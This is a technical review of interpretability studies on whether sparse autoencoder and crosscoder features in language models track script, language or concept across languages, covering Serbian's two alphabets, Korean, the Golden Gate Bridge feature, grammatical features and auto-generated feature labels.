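Few Russians write whole articles in Latin letters, so romanising Russian text makes it unusual as well as changing its script. Serbian has two everyday alphabets, so changing the script doesn't make the text unusual, and software can convert one alphabet to the other without loss. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) used Serbian to test features in Gemma 3 models of five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

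The data consisted of 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and in both Serbian alphabets. For each text, Karne recorded which of about 65,000 autoencoder features were active at the last token, in three or four layers per model. These are the average overlaps between the sets of active features:

| Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in the two alphabets | 0.58 |
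| Serbian sentence in one alphabet, its paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

A sentence and its paraphrase in the same alphabet had an average overlap of 0.54, slightly below the 0.58 for the same sentence in two alphabets. Karne concludes that the features depend more on meaning than on spelling, although a difference of 0.04 on 30 sentences is weak evidence for ranking the two. Unrelated sentences in the same alphabet also had an average overlap of 0.28, counting English as well as Serbian. This baseline is better evidence, and it suggests that sharing an alphabet adds little to the overlap at the last token.

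The overlap between the two alphabets rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while the overlap for unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. Verma and colleagues' averages also rose with model size, from 0.11 to 0.25. Larger models may therefore separate scripts less under both methods.

### The factorial design

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, a larger study by the same researcher, added Russian and varied script, language, wording and meaning in different combinations. These variations were mainly preparation for a test of feature labels, but the overlaps are also directly relevant to the question of script.

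The study used 300 FLORES+ sentences in four versions: English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters. It paired each version with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script, for a total of 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest.

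The main model was Gemma 3 27B, with a dictionary of about 16,000 features for each of its 62 layers. As in the earlier study, a feature counted as active if it fired at the last token. At layer 31, a text had about 22 active features on average. The last column below converts each overlap into the number of features that two texts would have in common if both had exactly 22:

| What changes | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Features in common, out of 22 |
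|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and its Russian translation | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and its Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 | 5 |

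The gap between 0.39 and 0.13 shows the effect of meaning, because the texts in each pair share no script, language or wording. The overlap for meaning peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and fell towards the output.

The baseline for script paired a Serbian Cyrillic sentence with an unrelated Russian one, so the two shared only an alphabet. The baseline for language paired a Serbian Cyrillic sentence with an unrelated Serbian one in Latin letters. Overlap between Serbian's two alphabets was far above its baseline and stayed high until it dropped sharply near the output. Overlap between Serbian and Russian was high in the early layers and declined through the second half of the model.

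The four changes in the table can't be strictly ranked by size. The wording comparison uses English and the script comparison uses Serbian, so they differ in language as well as in the type of change. Serbian and Russian are also closely related, and a more distant pair such as Korean and English might well have an overlap lower than 0.50. Translation also changes the words, so the language comparison includes some of the effect of wording.

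Tokenization explains little of the result. The Cyrillic sentences had on average 5.4 more tokens than their Latin versions, but the size of this difference accounted for only about 3% of the sentence-to-sentence variation in overlap. The four overlaps ranked in the same order with a dictionary 16 times as large and with more active features per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the overlaps were lower, and the one for script was 0.48 instead of 0.73.

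Both Serbian studies rely on the last token, which in most FLORES+ sentences is a full stop. The full stop is the same in both alphabets, so it adds some overlap to every comparison, including the baselines. It may also hide script features, because a feature that fires on Cyrillic letters could fail to fire on punctuation. The larger study repeated the analysis using averages over all tokens and got the same order, but these results varied erratically between layers and did not clearly separate related texts from unrelated ones.

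### Putting Spanish text before a Korean noun

A Korean feature could also depend on the language of the surrounding text. Deng and colleagues tested this by changing the text before a word but not the word itself. They had GPT-4o write five simple sentences in each language, all ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. They then measured how strongly language-specific features in Gemma 2 2B activated on the noun, both at the end of the sentence and on its own.

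The Spanish feature was more active on French and Korean nouns when they followed Spanish text than when they stood alone, though less active than on Spanish nouns in the same position. Following Spanish text, the French feature was also less active on French nouns, and the Korean feature was less active on Korean nouns. Both the increase and the decrease were larger for French nouns than for Korean nouns, and both were greater in deeper layers. Deng and colleagues found the same patterns with text in other languages before the noun.

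Because the noun stays the same, this is the best evidence in the four papers that the Korean feature responds to more than Hangul. The feature may well still respond to Hangul, combining the script of the current word with evidence from the words before it.

Deng and colleagues suggest that French changes more because it is more similar to Spanish. The script could also be responsible. Many French nouns are made of word pieces that also occur in Spanish, so the model needs the context to identify their language, while a noun in Hangul is almost certainly Korean whatever comes before it.

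The experiment has two gaps. A noun that stands alone has no context, so some of the decrease might occur after any text. Measuring the Korean feature on the same noun after Korean text and after a string of digits would separate the effect of Spanish from the effect of having a context. The Spanish text also differs from Korean in script, so the feature could be responding to Latin letters. Serbian could settle this because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic. If a Serbian feature tracks language rather than script, it should be about as active on a Cyrillic noun after Serbian text in Latin letters as after Serbian text in Cyrillic. Any of these tests would need more data than the current five sentences per language.

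### Why the two script results differ

Verma and colleagues found that rewriting a language in another script replaces most of its language-associated features, with an overlap of 0.11 to 0.25. In the factorial study, changing the script left most active features in place, with an overlap of 0.73. At least four differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

Verma and colleagues compare only the features that SAE-LAPE selects for telling languages apart, while the Serbian studies compare every active feature, including those for topics, grammar and punctuation. Both results can therefore be true of the same sentence. Suppose a Serbian sentence has 22 active features in each alphabet, 19 of them shared and 3 specific to that alphabet. The overlap of all active features is 19/25, or 0.76. If SAE-LAPE selects only the alphabet-specific features, the overlap of selected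 features is 0.

**How natural the spelling is.** The factorial study's explanation is that romanised text is mostly artificial and rare in training data, while both Serbian alphabets are in everyday use. This could account for much of the result for Korean, which the models hardly understand in Latin letters. It works less well for Russian, because the larger models translate romanised Russian well but, according to Verma and colleagues, still use largely separate features for it. However, a model may understand a spelling it has seldom seen. The Serbian alphabets are also not equally common, although *One Language, Two Scripts* assumes they are. The later study cites an estimate of 70% Latin to 30% Cyrillic. Latin-script Serbian also closely resembles Croatian and Bosnian, so the models have probably been trained on even more text like it.

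SAE-LAPE uses every token and keeps only features that fire often. The Serbian studies use the last token, where features for particular letters are less likely to fire.

Verma and colleagues studied Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, whereas the main Serbian results come from Gemma 3. The closest comparison is between two Llama models of about 8 billion parameters, where the overlap is about 0.25 for romanised text in Llama 3 8B and 0.48 for Serbian in Llama 3.1 8B. If these closely related models behave alike, the choice of model accounts for about half of the gap between 0.25 and 0.73, and the other three differences between the studies account for the rest. This estimate is rough because the dictionaries differ too.

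The choice of features is probably the most important of the four, since it would produce a large gap even with the same text and model. If so, the two results measure different things. Most of what a model represents about a Serbian sentence stays the same when the alphabet changes, but the few features that best identify the language may change.

### An experiment that would decide between the explanations

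None of the four papers applies both methods to the same texts. A study could do so with one model and one dictionary, using Serbian and Russian texts, each written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Both languages are Slavic, but only Serbian is commonly written in both alphabets.

For each pair, the researchers would calculate the overlap of SAE-LAPE's selected features and the overlap of all active features. They would calculate the second one at the last token of the sentence and again at the last token of every word. Words correspond one to one between the alphabets, so the comparison is possible even though the tokens differ. The explanations predict different results:

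| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Choice of features | Selected features overlap little and all active features overlap a lot, in both Serbian and Russian |
| Natural spelling | Both overlaps are high for Serbian and low for Russian |
| Last token | All active features overlap a lot at the end of the sentence but much less at the ends of words, in both languages |
| Model | The same texts and methods give clearly different results in Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 27B |

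The study would need every combination because more than one explanation may be right. It should also use the same comparison languages throughout. Verma and colleagues seem to have romanised all the non-Latin languages together, which changes what each language is compared with. The comparison languages should not include Croatian or Bosnian, because SAE-LAPE would also assign them many of the features for Latin-script Serbian. Selecting features separately from each half of the same Cyrillic corpus would give a realistic ceiling for the overlap.

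The same texts could be used to classify individual features, which the published overlaps cannot do. A feature that fires on Serbian in both alphabets but not on Russian responds to the language. One that fires on both languages in Cyrillic but on neither in Latin letters responds to the script. A feature that fires only on Serbian in Cyrillic depends on both language and script, or responds to particular tokens. Counting the features of each kind would reveal more about the role of script than any average overlap.

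### Applying the tests to a Korean feature

Korean has no second everyday alphabet, so anyone interpreting a single Korean feature has to combine several imperfect tests. Verma and colleagues ran the first two tests below on sets of Korean features, and Deng and colleagues ran the third on their top-ranked ones. The last two are proposed tests that were not run in any of the four papers.

| Test text | Feature for the Korean language | Feature for Hangul | Feature for particular tokens |
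|---|---|---|---|
| Korean in Latin letters | active, if the model can read it | silent | silent |
| Korean with its words shuffled | active, perhaps more weakly | unchanged | unchanged |
| Korean noun after Spanish text | weaker than after Korean text | unchanged | unchanged |
| English spelled out in Hangul | silent or weak | active | active only where the tokens recur |
| Korean with some words in Chinese characters | active on those words | silent on those words | silent on those words |

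For the first test, it helps to have the model translate the romanised sentences and to keep only those it translates correctly, although there may be few.

Shuffling the words of a Korean text can test whether a feature tracks Korean sentence structure. If the feature fires just as much on the shuffled words, it probably does not depend on their order. The test cannot separate language from script, because a feature for either should still fire after shuffling.

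English spelled out in Hangul, such as 아이 러브 유 for "I love you", keeps the Korean script but removes the language, the reverse of the romanisation test. Whole sentences work best, because Korean has borrowed many English words and a feature for Korean could reasonably fire on 러브 alone. The model may also process the sentence as Korean at first, so activity towards the end is better evidence for a script feature than activity on the first few words.

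The last test uses the mixed script once common in Korean newspapers and legal texts, which wrote many words of Chinese origin in Chinese characters and left the verb endings and particles in Hangul. For example, 대통령 ("president") appeared as 大統領. The model's training data probably contains more of this than of long romanised passages. A feature for Korean should still fire on such words in a Korean sentence, while a feature for Hangul should fire only on the text around them. The same characters mean "president" in Japanese, so if the Korean feature follows the language, it should be much less active on them in a Japanese sentence.

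## Testing whether a feature follows a concept across languages

Some features keep firing when a sentence is translated, which suggests that they follow its content. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes the best-known example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It fires on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

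### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from a dictionary of about 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To test its specificity, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations. Essentially all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to similar bridges, monuments and other San Francisco landmarks.

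There is much less evidence from other languages. The researchers took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in various languages and removed any English text in brackets. They show six of these sentences, including ones in Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. On each one, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

That is very unlikely to be chance. Shared tokens can't explain the Russian and Greek results either, because even "San Francisco" appears in Cyrillic or Greek letters in those sentences. The Vietnamese sentence is weaker evidence because it contains the name in Latin letters.

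Still, even if the six sentences were a random sample, firing on all of them would rule out only firing rates below 61% at the 95% confidence level. Templeton and colleagues call this a basic check and explain that they had trouble measuring sensitivity. The sentences also have much in common besides the bridge, such as San Francisco and the strait, so a feature for San Francisco landmarks would fire on them too. The 1,000 rated activations are evidence against that interpretation, but they do not show how the feature responds to Korean text about other bridges.

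The same paper contains a better-designed test, for a feature that responds to errors in computer code. The feature fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. These results show that it is neither limited to Python nor a general typo detector.

### Three tests for a shared feature

A feature that follows a concept across languages should pass three tests:

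1. It fires on the concept in each language.
2. It stays silent on text in the same languages that lacks the concept.
3. Changing its activation has the same effect on the model in each language.

The second test is the easiest to forget. Suppose researchers have English and Korean sentences that mention a bridge and others that do not, and they count the share of sentences on which each of four features fires:

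| Feature | English, bridge | English, no bridge | Korean, bridge | Korean, no bridge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 85% | 1% | bridges, in both languages |
| B | 90% | 88% | 90% | 87% | something in nearly every sentence |
| C | 90% | 1% | 3% | 1% | bridges, in English only |
| D | 5% | 4% | 90% | 88% | Korean text |

A researcher who tested only the bridge sentences would count both A and B as shared. A simple score separates them by taking the difference between the two kinds of sentence in each language and keeping the smallest:

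$$c = \min_L \big[\,P(\text{fires} \mid \text{concept}, L) - P(\text{fires} \mid \text{no concept}, L)\,\big]$$

Feature A scores 0.84, and the others score 0.02 or less.

The score is more informative when the comparison sentences are about related topics. If they are about cooking, a feature for architecture or travel will score as high as one for bridges. Sentences about tunnels, rivers and towers make a harder test. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the comparison should include other bridges and other sights in San Francisco, in every language.

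The third test is necessary because a feature's firing does not show that the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects the model's output in English, but not that it would do the same in a Korean conversation.

### Number, gender and tense in 23 languages

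Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied many more languages and included causal tests. They compared Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya 23 8B, which Cohere built for 23 languages. Their sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which linguists have marked the grammar of every word. They proceeded in four steps:

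1. For each language and grammatical property, such as gender in French, they trained a simple classifier. Its input was the model's residual stream at layer 16, summed over the tokens of a sentence.
2. They trained an autoencoder for each model at the same layer, on 250 million tokens of The Pile, a mostly English collection.
3. They estimated how much each feature contributed to each classifier's output and kept the 32 most influential features.
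4. They measured how far these lists of 32 overlapped between languages.

The estimate in step 3 avoids rerunning the model once for every feature. If $m$ is the classifier's output and $a$ is a feature's activation, the effect of changing the activation from $a_{\text{clean}}$ to $a_{\text{patch}}$ is roughly the slope times the change:

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

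Brinkmann and colleagues used a more accurate version that takes the slope at several points along the way.

The overlap reached 50% for some properties, which means that two lists of 32 features had about 21 in common. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Overlap was higher for properties that more languages have, such as grammatical number, and it was similar in the two models with a few exceptions.

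Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features and tested the classifiers again. In Llama, removing every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages reduced average performance to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so a small group accounted for most of the drop. For comparison, they also removed the features that were on only one language's list. They conclude that the classifiers rely mainly on shared features.

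This is good evidence that the classifiers use the same features in different languages, but it does not show that those features are specific to grammar. A feature that fires on every token could influence all the classifiers, and removing it could harm them all. To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues compared the sets of shared features for different grammatical values, such as plural and feminine. The sets overlapped by 13.9% on average, so most of the features were not all-purpose. Singular and masculine overlapped by 40.6%, probably because many languages mark both on the same word, as French does with *il* ("he").

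Zhang, Yu and colleagues test whether models use the same internal circuit where English and Chinese share a grammatical process. As a useful control, they also test whether models use different circuits where the grammar differs. For example, Chinese verbs do not change form for tense, so a feature that seems to track past-tense endings should not fire on Chinese text. If it does, it may be tracking past time instead of grammar.

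The similarity between Llama and Aya is also limited evidence about the models themselves, because both autoencoders were trained on mostly English text. Their dictionaries may lack features for grammar that English does not have. Shared features would then dominate the lists even if Aya itself had many language-specific ones.

### Changing the grammar of a translation

Brinkmann and colleagues also tested whether features affect the model's own output, not just a classifier's, by changing single features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. For each property, they picked one shared feature whose examples were easy to interpret and set it to a multiple of its highest observed activation. They then used their classifiers to check whether the translation had changed, for instance from present to past tense, on 64 examples per setting.

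One feature was often enough to make the change, usually without altering other grammatical properties, but for some properties it was often not enough. The researchers also had to tune the strength for each property and language, and some translations became nonsense. This supports a shared effect in a loose sense, because the same direction can push several languages towards the past tense, but not equally strongly.

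Some features strongly affected a classifier but had little effect on what the model wrote, so a feature can pass a causal test based on classifiers and fail one based on translations.

Another way to test whether languages share features is to train a classifier on one language and apply it to another. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for toxic text in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, using Gemma Scope features and five languages. Classifiers trained on English worked in the other languages, but moderately worse than classifiers trained directly on each language. This is consistent with languages sharing some features, though differences in topic and labelling between the languages' toxic texts may also contribute to the gap. Translating the inputs did not close the gap, which suggests that language is not the only cause.

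### One question in three languages

Brinkmann and colleagues looked at one layer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced features through all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one case study, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This relative of the sparse autoencoder imitates the model's MLPs with sparse features. Replacing the MLPs with these features let the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They then grouped features with related meanings by hand and drew the connections as a graph.

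The three graphs have the same structure. Shared features represent smallness and the request for an opposite, and together they activate shared features for largeness. Language-specific features represent the language of the question and steer the answer towards "big" or its French or Chinese equivalent. Language-specific features are most common near the input and output, and shared ones in the middle layers. The sharing is not entirely symmetrical, because English seems to act partly as the default output language.

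*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a test of this account on the original model. Replacing the features for "opposite" with ones for "synonym", the features for "small" with ones for "hot", or the features for one language with those for another changed the answers accordingly. If changing only the language features produces the same answer in another language, the features for the concept cannot be tied to the original language.

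It is unclear how far the result extends, because it concerns only one question in three languages. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists, not that it is typical, and their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Grouping features by hand can also hide differences, since a group for "small" may mix features that fire in all three languages with features that fire in only one.

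Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Comparing only two models doesn't establish that size causes the difference, because their training may also differ.

### How sharing develops during training

A family of models trained on the same text gives better evidence about the effect of model size. Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, studied the LLM-jp models, which range from 150 million to 3.7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, including 950 billion in English and 592 billion in Japanese. They trained separate autoencoders for different training stages, layers and model sizes, each on equal amounts of English and Japanese Wikipedia.

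One test uses only the tokens on which a feature reaches at least 70% of its maximum activation. A feature counts as English or Japanese if more than 90% of these tokens are in that language, and otherwise as mixed. Because the test ignores weaker activations, it could classify a feature as Japanese even if the feature fires weakly throughout English text.

Mixed features do not necessarily follow a concept, so the researchers also measured whether the tokens that activate a feature have related meanings. They grouped tokens with similar embeddings and compared the entropy over groups with the entropy over individual tokens:

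$$R = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{groups}}}{H_{\text{tokens}}}$$

In their example, 50% of a feature's activations are on "dog", 40% on "cat" and 10% on "hat". The base-10 entropy over tokens is 0.41. Grouping "dog" and "cat" reduces it to 0.14, so $R$ is about 0.66. A score near 1 means the feature responds to many different tokens with similar meanings, or to a single token.

In layer 14 of the largest model, the features went through three phases:

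| Training tokens so far | Mixed features | Meaning score | What typical features respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 billion | most features | low | no clear pattern, in either language |
| 0.4 to 4 billion | share falls sharply | rises | "give", "gave" and "given"; or the names of countries in Japanese |
| More than 4 billion | share rises again | stays high | "assign" and 割り当て ("assign"); or "ritual" and 儀式 ("ritual") |

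Most features were mixed at the start of training, before the model had learned much about either language. A count of mixed features alone would therefore have made the model look most bilingual when its features were close to random.

The later rise in mixed features was strongest in the middle layers and larger in the 3.7-billion-parameter model than in the 150-million-parameter one. This supports the idea that larger models share more features across languages, at least for English and Japanese.

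However, a feature can get a perfect meaning score without following a concept across languages. For example, a feature that fires only on the digit 7 can be mixed, because both languages use the digit, and it scores 1 because it responds to a single token. It follows a shared symbol rather than a concept with a different word in each language. Counting only features that respond to different tokens in the two languages would exclude such cases.

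Inaba and colleagues also tested whether the mixed features help the model predict text. They ran the same text through the fully trained model and an early version trained on about 40 billion tokens. They then took the contribution of 5,000 selected features in the fully trained model and added 10% of it to the early version. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 22.43 to 21.96 with mixed features, 22.28 with English features and 22.17 with Japanese features. Even on English text, the mixed features improved predictions more than the English features did. The mixed features may have fired more often or more strongly, so this result does not show that shared meaning caused the gain.

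Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, studied 26 training stages of EuroLLM 1.7B and found shared concepts early on, which seems to contradict the account of separate learning followed by sharing. They used whole activation vectors instead of features. For example, they averaged the model's activations from translating the word for "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian, then inserted the average while the model translated the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the model wrote *moulin*, the French for "mill", the average had transferred the concept without changing the output language.

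Across 256 pairs of concepts, inserting activations from other languages usually produced the right word at least as often as ordinary translation did. Some of the apparent improvement came from changes in behaviour rather than in the ability to translate. The model sometimes copied French words that are spelled like English ones, such as *coin* ("corner"), instead of translating them, so an intervention that stops the copying raises the score even if the model is no better at translating.

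The two studies may not conflict. EuroLLM was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so 26 evenly spaced stages would be about 150 billion tokens apart. The separate phase in LLM-jp ended after about 4 billion tokens. If EuroLLM had a similar phase, it could have ended before the first stage Körner and colleagues tested.

### Crosscoders: one feature with several decoders

An ordinary autoencoder gives each feature one direction, whatever the language of the text, while a crosscoder gives each feature a separate direction for every language or model it compares. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) uses a crosscoder to study parliamentary speeches in English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish.

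Their crosscoder takes one sentence from each language at a time. If $\mathbf{x}_L$ is the model's average activation on the sentence in language $L$, the encoder combines the five vectors into one list of feature strengths $f_j$, and each language has its own decoder:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_L = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{L} + \mathbf{b}^{L}$$

The length of $\mathbf{d}_j^{L}$ shows how much feature $j$ contributes in language $L$. Bhatia and colleagues call a feature shared if its longest direction is at most four times as long as its shortest. They call it specific if the longest is at least four times as long as the second longest, and mixed if neither rule applies.

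The lengths depend partly on how training keeps the features sparse, so they don't measure sharing directly. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways in which an L1 penalty can make a shared feature look specific. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, but the same mathematics applies to languages.

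### How an L1 penalty hides sharing

An L1 penalty adds a cost to each feature in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its directions:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \sum_L \lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{L} \rVert$$

Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length $a_L$ to the model's activations in language $L$, and the crosscoder rebuilds a length $u_L = f_j\lVert \mathbf{d}_j^{L} \rVert$ of it. Training then minimises $(a_L - u_L)^2 + \lambda u_L$ for each language, and the solution is

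$$u_L = \max\!\left(0,\; a_L - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The penalty subtracts the same amount in every language. With $\lambda = 2$ it subtracts 1, so a concept that contributes 3 in English and 1 in Korean ends up with lengths of 2 and 0. The true ratio is 3, so the concept counts as shared under Bhatia and colleagues' rule, but the crosscoder shows a feature that exists only in English. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The Korean contribution is still in the model, but it is now part of the reconstruction error.

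The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even if the concept is equally strong in both languages. One shared feature that contributes 2 in each language has a penalty of $\lambda(2 + 2)$, the same as the $2\lambda + 2\lambda$ for two separate features, one for each language. The L1 penalty therefore does not favor the shared feature. A limit on the number of active features does, because the shared feature counts once toward the limit and the separate features count twice.

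To find such cases, Minder and colleagues ask how well a supposedly specific feature explains the original activations on the other side. For a feature that looks English-only, this means finding the multiple $\beta$ of its English direction that best fits the Korean activations:

$$\beta_{\text{Ko}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta\, f_j(i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{En}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{Ko}}(i) \rVert^2$$

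They calculate $\beta_{\text{En}}$ in the same way and take the ratio $\beta_{\text{Ko}}/\beta_{\text{En}}$. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is language-specific, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is shared. If the concept has the same direction in both languages, the ratio in the example above would be about 1/3, so the check would detect the Korean signal that the penalty had hidden.

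In a comparison of base and chat models, an L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model. Most showed signs of shrinkage or decoupling. A crosscoder that used BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a batch of texts and has no L1 penalty, largely avoided both problems.

Bhatia and colleagues therefore use BatchTopK and apply a version of the same check. They also train a control crosscoder on sentences with shuffled languages. The control should have no language-specific features, and they require the real crosscoder to have at least twice as many as the control.

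Another problem is that the sentences they combine are similar in length and broad policy topic but are not translations of one another. If the English sentence mentions a bridge and the Polish one does not, a feature that detects "bridge" in the English sentence will barely help predict the Polish activations, so its Polish direction will be short. The crosscoder could end up with one bridge feature for English and another for Polish, even if the model represents bridges identically in both. Minder and colleagues avoid this because they run both of their models on the same text, and the equivalent for languages would be to use a parallel corpus.

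### When high overlap means little

Overlap between languages can also come from features that fire on nearly everything. Suppose every sentence activates 50 features, 30 of which fire on almost any text. Two unrelated sentences then have an overlap of at least 30/70, or 0.43. If a sentence and its translation share another 5 features, their overlap is 35/65, or 0.54. This overstates how much content they share, because without the 30 common features their overlap is only 5/35, or 0.14.

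Overlap therefore needs a baseline from unrelated sentences in the same two languages. The factorial study's overlap of 0.39 for English and Russian paraphrases, for example, compares with a baseline of 0.13. Repeating the calculation without features that fire on more than, say, 10% of sentences also helps, although this may remove some common grammatical features along with the all-purpose ones.

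A matching test is harder to pass by accident. The test could use, for example, 1,000 English sentences and their Korean translations, and match each English sentence to the Korean one with the most similar set of features. Features that fire on every sentence do not help pick out the right translation, so matching on them alone would do no better than chance, which is about one correct match in 1,000. Names and digits do help, so the test should exclude sentence pairs that share them.

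The same caution applies to crosscoders. Bhatia and colleagues set theirs to keep about 10% of features active, which for Llama 3.1 8B is about 800 of the 8,192 features at a time. The Llama dictionaries that Andrylie and colleagues used keep 32 active. With so many active at once in the crosscoder, a feature may count as shared because it helps a little with every sentence.

### When a shared feature seems to be missing

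A feature that fires on bridges in English but not in Korean may be specific to English, or the dictionary may represent Korean bridges with more general features. Templeton and colleagues found a similar gap within English. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. They point out that two general features can together identify something that has no feature of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

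Rare concepts are the most likely to lack their own feature. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. In a mostly English corpus, a particular bridge may be mentioned often enough in English to get its own feature, but not in Korean. The dictionary might then have a bridge feature that works only in English and a landmark feature that works in both languages. Someone who compared these features would conclude that the model shares the concept of a landmark across the two languages but not the concept of that bridge, even though the difference came from the autoencoder's training text.

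Feature splitting can also make a shared concept look language-specific. Templeton and colleagues found that a single San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A shared feature could likewise split by language, so it is worth checking a narrower dictionary for a shared feature before calling the concept language-specific.

The feature's pre-activation, its value before the threshold, can help distinguish these cases. Suppose it averages 4.0 on English sentences about bridges, 1.5 on Korean ones and 0 on other text in both languages, and the threshold is 2.0. The feature is inactive in Korean, but its pre-activation still clearly responds to the concept.

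If the pre-activation is also near zero in Korean, the next step is to compare the model's own activations without the autoencoder. For each language, subtract the mean activation on sentences without the concept from the mean on sentences with it:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_L = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{concept},L} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{no concept},L}$$

If $\boldsymbol{\delta}_{\text{En}}$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}_{\text{Ko}}$ point in similar directions, the model represents something about bridges in the same way in both languages, but the dictionary lacks a single feature for it. The sentences without bridges should mention other landmarks, so that the shared direction doesn't just reflect a broader concept such as landmarks. If the directions differ, the claim that the feature is specific to English is more convincing, provided that the model understands the Korean sentences.

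## Whether automatically written labels hold in other languages

A label such as "bridges" doesn't specify a language, so a reader will probably assume that the feature responds to mentions of bridges in any language. But the language model that wrote the label was probably shown only the examples that activated the feature most strongly, which may all have been in English. The usual tests of a label use the same kind of text, so they rarely reveal whether the label holds in other languages.

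### How a label gets its score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat a label as a classifier. Anyone who knows the label should be able to tell which texts the feature fires on. The paper introduced several tests based on this idea, two of which are now common. In detection, a language model reads the label and a set of new passages, then decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether the marks are in the right places. Guessing gives 50% accuracy if the right answer is yes for half the passages.

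Fuzzing and detection can give the same label very different scores. Suppose a feature fires on commas in Korean text and has the label "commas". The label scores well on fuzzing because it helps to pick out the passages with marked commas, but badly on detection because passages in every language contain commas. Fuzzing scores correlated best with human ratings of labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.59 for detection, but they would be misleading for this feature.

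Scores also depend on how strongly the feature fires in the test passages. Paulo and colleagues tested labels for more than 500 features on passages across the full range of activation strengths. Compared with labels written from a random sample, labels written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting passages where the feature was inactive, but they missed more of its weak firings. A test that used only the strongest firings would not have shown this difference. However, sampling from the whole range made some labels too broad to mean much.

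Andrylie and colleagues used the same method for their 540 language-specific features. GPT-4.1 wrote each label from the feature's 40 strongest examples, and a model then tested the label on 50 texts where the feature fires, at all strengths, and 50 where it does not. Precision averaged 0.85 and recall 0.64. Using a label with exactly these scores, the model would correctly identify 32 of the 50 texts where the feature fires and wrongly flag about 6 of the other 50. Andrylie and colleagues attribute the low recall to the use of the strongest examples, which often come from one language or a few, so the label does not describe weaker firings in other languages.

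This explanation fits the Korean feature whose label mentions King Sejong and matched only 2 of 50 texts. The label "Korean text" would probably have matched nearly all of them, because the feature fires almost only on Korean text.

The precision of 0.85 also depends on the feature firing on half the test texts. If it fired on 1 text in 100, with the same error rates for the label, precision would be about 0.05.

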